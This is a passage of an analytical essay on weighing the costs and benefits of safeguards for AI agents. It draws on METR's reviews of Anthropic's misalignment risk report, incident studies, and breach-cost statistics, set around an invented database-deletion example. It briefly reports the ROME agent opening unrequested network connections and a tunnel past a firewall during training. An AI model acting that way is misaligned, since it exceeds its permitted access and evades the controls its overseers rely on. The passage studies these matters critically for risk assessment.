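Excessive optimism about controls is hardest to notice when nothing has gone wrong. When an organisation with controls avoids disaster, it credits the controls, although a disaster may have been unlikely even without them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It gives several separate reasons. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring how the models are used inside the company. Anthropic rates these safeguards as likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about and from those that appear only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has a hidden misalignment that affects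 everything it does.

METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

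Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It is therefore an informed second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning and does not test the safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

It matters whether safeguards or weak capabilities are preventing harm, because capabilities are growing. Suppose that weak capabilities prevent 99% of possible harms and safeguards stop half of the rest, so that 0.5% get through. If a more capable model no longer has those limitations, 50% get through. Harm increases a hundredfold even though the safeguards work as well as before. Anyone who had credited the safeguards with the original safety record would have badly underestimated this risk.

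There are signs that this protection is weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate November assessment for which Anthropic supplied extensive private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. However, METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

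The appointment company could make the same mistake with its approval rule. Suppose it goes a year without a deletion. At the assumed rate of 0.5 attempts a year, that would happen 61% of the time if the rule were useless, and 82% of the time if the rule stopped 60% of attempts. A year without a deletion therefore raises the odds that the rule works by only about a third. The log of refused commands is more informative. If it shows two refused attempts to delete the live database, the company can credit the rule. If it shows none, the agent probably never tried that year.

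### Comparing the plan with similar past projects

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most realistic.

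The students had missed deadlines before, but they did not use that experience. In a later experiment, recalling past projects was not enough to correct people's predictions. The optimism disappeared when the researchers also had them explain how that experience applied to the present task. Outside observers tended to predict finishing dates that were too late.

Large organisations make similar errors. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) studied 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, with rail projects exceeding their budgets by an average of 45%. They later found that new railways carried only about half as many passengers as forecast. The passenger finding is more relevant to paired scenarios because it concerns benefits.

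Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, builds on Kahneman and Tversky's work. The planner finds a group of similar past projects, looks at the whole range of their results, and estimates where the new project would fall. The planner should depart from the average only if there is evidence that the new project is different. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on construction projects and found that it predicted cost and duration better than two standard techniques. The method is less dependable for AI controls because few similar projects have been recorded, and an author can pick the group that gives the most convenient answer.

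The appointment company's calculation assumed that approval fails 40% of the time, which allows for tired engineers but not for somebody switching the rule off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, which gives a rough starting point for estimating how often that happens. If the company's rule is also off a quarter of the time and stops 60% of attempts when it is on, it stops only 45% overall. The benefit-cost ratio then falls from 1.33 to 1.21.

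### The Treasury's adjustments for optimism

The UK Treasury made this kind of comparison routine. The consultants Mott MacDonald examined 50 large public projects, and the Treasury used their results in guidance that accompanied the 2003 edition of the Green Book and gives a range of percentages to add to the estimated cost and duration of each type of project.

| Type of project | Addition to capital cost |
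|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–200% |

An appraiser starts at the upper figure and reduces it only if there is evidence that the team has dealt with the usual causes of overruns, such as a vague specification or an inexperienced contractor. If a software team had dealt with half of its project's risks, the appraiser would add 100% to the estimated cost, doubling it.

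In the running example, the new backups cost $50,000 a year and the approval step $200,000. The Treasury's figures are for capital costs, so applying them to a yearly cost is only a rough test. Adding 200% to the cost of the backups would raise it to $150,000 and the total to $350,000. The two controls together would then avoid losses of only 0.95 times their cost, so they would no longer be worth buying as a pair. The backups alone would still avoid losses of 1.43 times their cost.

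It is unclear how much these adjustments have improved decisions. A planner who expects the Treasury to add 50% can submit a lower estimate, and a contractor who knows about the larger budget may find a way to spend it. Flyvbjerg argues that many forecasts are wrong because the forecasters want approval, and a correction for honest error does little to stop them. The table also covers costs but not benefits, and the most doubtful figure for an AI control is usually how much harm it prevents. An author has to adjust that figure separately, and the sensitivity tests described earlier can show how large an adjustment would change the recommendation.

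### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem" in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) to identify how a plan might go wrong, which percentages do not show. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then reads them out in turn. Staff who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so as part of the task. At the appointment company, the leader might say that it is next March and the clinics have lost their bookings despite both controls. An engineer who has been approving prompts without reading them might then admit it.

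The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people are 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened. The experiment measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington also attributed the difference to people being told that the outcome was certain, not to looking back from the future. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is weak, but the study did not measure whether the students' doubts were right. A premortem takes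 less than an hour, so it is still worth doing to find questions to investigate with a drill or a search of the records.

### A third version in which the controls partly fail

The premortem also supplies material for a third version of the incident, between the unmanaged and managed cases. Suppose that in the running example an engineer switched off the approval rule in the spring, during a large clean-up of test data, and forgot to turn it back on. The password for the new backup account expired nine days before the incident. The backup job has failed every night since, and the warnings go to the address of someone who has left. At 10.40 on Wednesday, the agent deletes the live database.

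The outcome depends on whether the company still makes its Sunday copy, a detail that neither of the other versions had to mention. If it does, it restores that copy and is about as badly off as without the new controls. If it cancelled the Sunday copy because the new backup seemed to make it unnecessary, its newest data are nine days old instead of two and a half, and the new control has made the incident worse. The company can prevent this by keeping the old copy until the new backup has passed several test restorations.

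Something very similar happened in January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. An engineer trying to fix a fault deleted the live database by mistake, and GitLab discovered that none of its five methods of backing up or copying data was working reliably. One had been failing because of a software mismatch, and the emails that should have warned the staff never arrived. The company lost about six hours of data, and would have lost more if an engineer had not happened to make a copy for testing that day.

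The third version should show a likely failure rather than the worst one, or readers will dismiss it. Somebody other than the control's supporter should choose the failure, since an author can always find a partial one that does little harm. The version should also give the failure's probability. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that when people wrote pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks, their predictions hardly changed, because they thought the scenarios unlikely. A board could dismiss the third version for the same reason, unless the author points out that both controls fail in about 17% of attempts in the company's second calculation.

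## From the comparison to a case for spending

An engineer at the appointment company takes the two versions of the Wednesday incident to the board and asks for $250,000 a year. The version with the controls ends better, but that is not yet a reason to pay, because an author can write a story in which almost any precaution helps. The argument for spending needs four more premises:

1. The incident will happen often enough to matter.
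2. The controls will reduce the loss by enough, averaged over all the ways the incident could go and not only the one in the story.
3. The reduction is worth more than the controls cost, including staff time and blocked work.
4. The money would not do more good elsewhere.

A benefit-cost calculation covers the first three if its figures describe the right events, but often they don't. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, and the company Token Security. Two thirds of organisations had suffered a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents in the past year. If incidents strike independently and at the same rate everywhere, that is about 1.1 per organisation per year. An attempted deletion costs the appointment company $1,025,000 on average with its present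 precautions. The engineer would probably overstate the expected loss by multiplying these two figures, because the survey counted incidents of many kinds, and few of them can have been as bad as losing a live database. The result would be over $1.1m a year, more than twice the company's own estimate.

Sellers of security products often leave out the cost. The software security company Cycode writes that reducing exposure early brings the "biggest return", and cites breach costs that were $253,805 lower at firms that build security checks into software development. That figure doesn't subtract the price of the checks. It is also per breach, so a firm with one breach in ten years would save about $25,000 a year, less than the cost of employing one engineer.

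The fourth premise is the easiest to forget, because a paired scenario contains only the controls its author had in mind. Suppose an engineer could spend two weeks a year, at a cost of $10,000, finding old tokens and restricting their permissions, and that this halved attempted deletions. This would avoid $256,250 in losses a year. It would also halve what any later control could save, because only half as many attempts would remain.

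### Why each control needs its own comparison

The engineer's $250,000 buys two controls, and the board could buy only one. The table uses the company's invented figures to show how much each control is worth, depending on which controls the company already has.

| Purchase | Precautions already in place | Avoided loss per year | Cost per year | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both controls | Present ones | $333,300 | $250,000 | 1.33 |
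| New backups | Present ones | $214,500 | $50,000 | 4.29 |
| Approval | Present ones | $247,500 | $200,000 | 1.24 |
| Approval | Present ones and new backups | $118,800 | $200,000 | 0.59 |
| New backups | Present ones and approval | $85,800 | $50,000 | 1.72 |

(In the third row, approval stops 54% of attempts, a shared cause makes the data unrecoverable in 10%, and the old backups restore just over half of the rest.)

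Approval alone is worth buying when compared with the present precautions. Once the company has the new backups, approval costs more than it saves, because a deletion is much cheaper to repair. The two controls' separate savings add up to $462,000, which is 39% more than the controls would save together. A board that saw only the first row would fund the package without noticing that four-fifths of the money goes to approval, which costs more than it adds to the savings from backups.

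The author should therefore start with the control that gives the most benefit for its price, then add the others one at a time, recalculating at each step. Some controls help only in combination, such as an alarm and the authority to switch the agent off, so the author should assess such a pair as a single purchase.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's ten incidents

In 2026 the CSA also published a paper that examines ten incidents involving AI agents and names controls that would have helped. The CSA acknowledges that the ten were not a random sample and that its own framework shapes the conclusions. Both facts limit what a board can conclude from the paper.

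Like any collection of failures, the ten cases can't show how often a control works. They can also make a useless control look important. If nine in ten companies lack some control, about nine in ten incidents will happen at companies without it, even if it does nothing. To learn more, the analyst would need to know how many similar companies lacked the control and had no incident.

The framework may also lead analysts to overlook remedies that someone else has to provide, because analysts who begin with a list of controls tend to match each incident to something on it. After the PocketOS deletion, for instance, one of the most useful changes was one that no customer could have bought as a control: the hosting provider made deletions reversible for 48 hours.

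One of the ten cases concerns ROME, an AI agent whose developers describe the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025). While they were training it, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When they compared the firewall's records with their own logs, they found that the agent had started the connections itself, although no task called for them. In one instance, it opened a tunnel to an outside computer, which could have let someone there get past the firewall.

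The developers suggest that this was a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Their account does not support the CSA's explanation, and it does not show which control would have helped. The developers describe a training environment that restricts each agent's network access, but they do not say whether those restrictions were on during the incident. If they were off, turning them on might have been enough. If they were on, the agent got around them, and a company that bought another restriction of the same kind might have been no safer.

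The CSA's list is still a good source of controls to consider. The engineer could check each one against the appointment company's chain of causes and discard any that don't act on a step in it.

### The Tech Jacks loss estimate

A published estimate may include a frequency and a cost and still be wrong. *AI Agents Deployed to Production Without Security Governance, Destructive Actions Reported* (Tech Jacks Solutions, May 2026), a security company's briefing produced with AI assistance, rates the danger as high, but its evidence is thin. Judging by their titles, most of its five listed sources are about other subjects, such as how to report software vulnerabilities.

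The company's separate loss estimate puts the damage from one destructive event at $500,000 to $5m, with a midpoint of $2.75m. For an organisation that runs agents without proper controls, Tech Jacks Solutions expects one event every 12 to 36 months, which is 0.33 to 1 a year. But its yearly total uses 0.06 to 0.15 events, or one every 7 to 17 years:

| Frequency used | Events per year | Expected loss at $2.75m per event |
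|---|---|---|
| In the published total | 0.06 to 0.15 | $165,000 to $412,500 (published as $170,000 to $420,000) |
| Stated in the text | 0.33 to 1 | $917,000 to $2.75m |

The stated frequency gives a loss about six times as large, which could easily reverse a decision. At the published total, a set of controls that costs $500,000 a year would not pay for itself even if it prevented every event. At the stated frequency, it would have to prevent 55% of events to break even at the low end of the range and 18% at the high end.

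The error makes the danger look smaller, so it was probably carelessness and not salesmanship. Correcting it would not make the estimate reliable. Tech Jacks inferred the frequency from reports of such events, which show that they happen but not how often. If it had used the full range of damage instead of the midpoint, the corrected loss would range from $167,000 to $5m. Tech Jacks then says that frequency "collapses significantly" once controls are in place, but it doesn't say by how much or what the controls cost. A reader therefore can't work out the avoided loss or the benefit-cost ratio.

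Tech Jacks labels its figures as illustrative and warns that they do not come from insurance data. Readers can find the mistake only because Tech Jacks also published its inputs, while many proposals give just the total.

### Firms with and without a practice

A case for spending can also rest on real cost data instead of invented scenarios. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's annual study of data breaches as the one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". For the latest edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Breaches cost an average of $4m at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security, and $5.93m at those that used none.

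IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the difference of $1.93m as "cost savings". IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article for executives, cites it as a reason to treat AI as a core control rather than optional spending. IBM's press release (2026) makes the stronger claim that companies that used these tools cut their costs by almost $2m. It doesn't mention that the comparison is between extensive use and none, so a company that bought one tool would belong to neither group.

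The two groups in this comparison are different firms, so it only resembles a paired scenario with real data. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that the study does not adjust for how well developed each firm's security already was. Well-run firms may be more likely to buy these tools and better at containing breaches for other reasons.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a breach costs $3.5m at a well-run firm and $6.5m at any other, and that the tools make no difference. If 83% of the extensive users are well run, their average cost is about $4m. If 19% of the firms without the tools are well run, their average is $5.93m. The extensive users would then average about $1.9m less per breach, even though the tools had saved nothing. The true effect is probably not zero, since faster detection ought to help, but the study can't separate it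 from the effects of other differences between the firms.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges in its methods section that the researchers omitted some variables and can't determine how far these explain the results. It also warns that the costs are extrapolations and that margins of error do not apply because the sample was not scientific. According to ComplexDiscovery, the 2026 edition has similar limitations, and IBM sells the kind of products its findings favour.

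The 2026 study also contains a much smaller figure for the same practice. It ranked 30 factors by how far breach costs at firms with each one differed from the average. Among the factors linked to lower costs, security checks during software development had the largest difference, the $253,805 that Cycode cites, so the difference for AI and automation must be smaller. The ranking compares users with the average, while the $1.93m figure compares the heaviest users with firms that have nothing. Anybody who quotes only the $1.93m has chosen the comparison most favourable to the tools. A buyer also can't add the differences together. The top four total about $908,000, but the study measured each factor in isolation, and firms that have one of these practices often have the others.

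Every firm in the study had a breach, so the figures leave out breaches that a control prevented. This can make a good control look harmful. Suppose a group of firms would suffer 80 small breaches at $1m each and 20 large ones at $10m each, an average of $2.8m. A control that stops 60 of the small ones reduces the total loss from $280m to $220m. But the average cost of the remaining breaches rises to $5.5m, and this rise is the only change a study of breached firms would record.

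IBM found that 92% of organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper controls over who could use their AI. But only 40% of all breached organisations reported having access controls on AI models and data, so most organisations with an AI breach would have lacked them even if the controls made no difference. The gap between 92% and the 60% of all breached organisations that did not report having controls is worth investigating, although a firm that has just had its AI breached may also judge its own controls more harshly.

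Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65m on average, compared with $4.32m for shorter ones. The law firm concludes that organisations need continued investment in detection, automated response and tabletop exercises, and mentions that it runs such exercises for clients. Faster containment probably does save money, but complicated breaches take longer and cost more whatever the victim does, so the $1.33m difference does not measure what an exercise would save.

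A better study would start tracking similar firms before some of them adopted a practice, and include the years in which nothing went wrong.

### When a precise probability is unnecessary

A security engineer could fairly reply that these objections are too strict. People buy smoke alarms without a reliable estimate of the chance of a fire. If a control is cheap and easy to undo, and the harm it prevents is severe, a company needs to know only that the probability of that harm is above some low threshold.

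Deleting the old token in the running example takes five minutes, or about $10 of an engineer's time. It is worth doing if it has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an incident that costs $1,025,000 on average. If something stops working, the engineer can create a new token. Arguing about the true probability would cost more than deleting the token. The new backups are harder to justify, but they save more than they cost if the agent tries to delete the database more often than once every eight and a half years.

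Waiting for better evidence is also risky. A company that puts off installing a backup may lose its database in the meantime. If it installs one and later finds it unnecessary, it can cancel the contract. This is a reason to try a reversible control early and decide afterwards whether to keep it.

One formal rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. For each option, the board works out the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. Suppose the board believes only that there will be between zero and one attempts a year. If it buys the new backups and there are no attempts, it wastes $50,000. If it doesn't buy them and there is one attempt a year, it forgoes a net saving of $379,000. The second loss is larger, so the board should buy the backups. Adding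 approval to the backups could waste $200,000, while going without it would forgo a net saving of at most $37,600, so the board should not add it.

The board still has to judge how often the incident happens, because the rule's result depends on the range it chooses. If the board thought two attempts a year were possible, the most it could miss by declining approval would rise to $275,200, and the rule would favour buying it.

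The engineer's reply is right about the token and the backups. It also supports two recommendations that Tech Jacks made alongside poor figures: narrow permissions for agents, and backups that do not depend on systems the agent can reach. Both make sense after PocketOS, however often such incidents occur. But the reply does not justify buying every control. Twenty controls at $10,000 each cost as much as the approval step. If the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any control, including one that duplicates another, so the board still has to compare them.

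A control that is too expensive to justify with this argument can sometimes be made cheaper. If approval requests that arrive at night waited until morning, the company would not need engineers on call and would save most of the $200,000, though some approvals would be delayed. Approval might then be worth a trial.

### What an honest proposal discloses

The proposal should state who would gain if the board agrees. An outside seller's interest is obvious, but an employee may have one too, for example if the engineer would run the new on-call team. An interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to have somebody else choose the failure rates.

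The proposal should list each important assumption, its source, and the value at which the recommendation would change. For the appointment company, this means stating that 0.5 attempts a year is a guess and that the two controls together cost more than they save below 0.375 attempts a year. The board should also see the options the engineer rejected, including the $10,000 token search.

The case for spending should state the residual risk alongside the savings. The company's calculation implies a permanent loss about once every 12 years even with both controls. Directors who learn this only after a loss may conclude that the controls failed, or that the engineer misled them.

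These statements are most useful when they appear next to the figure they qualify. IBM's warnings about its method are accurate, but an executive who reads only that AI saved $1.93m per breach will not see them. A short sentence would fit beside the figure, such as "firms that used these tools had cheaper breaches, possibly for other reasons."

### What to measure after the money is spent

When a control prevents an incident, there is little evidence that it did so. The clinics keep taking bookings, and nobody calls to report a problem. A year without a deletion is only weak evidence that the control works, so the proposal should include a commitment to measurements that don't require waiting for a disaster.

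For the backups, the company can restore a copy every month, time the process and check that the records are complete. For the approval rule, it can record how often the rule is switched on, how long engineers spend on requests and how many legitimate commands they refuse. Somebody should also review the refused commands, because a high count may only mean that the rule stops harmless work. The company can also count the old tokens that still give access to the live system, to see whether the danger is shrinking.

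The company could also plant a fake deletion request each month and decide in advance to end or redesign the approval step if engineers refuse fewer than four of the year's 12 fake requests. Engineers who would refuse 60% of such requests have less than a 2% chance of failing this test. Engineers who would refuse only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, have about a 93% chance of failing.

The company should set that threshold before it spends the money, and have someone other than the engineer report the result. Otherwise the engineer can present a poor score as a reason for more training, and a good one as proof that the whole package works. If the approval step fails, the company can stop paying for it and keep the backups.
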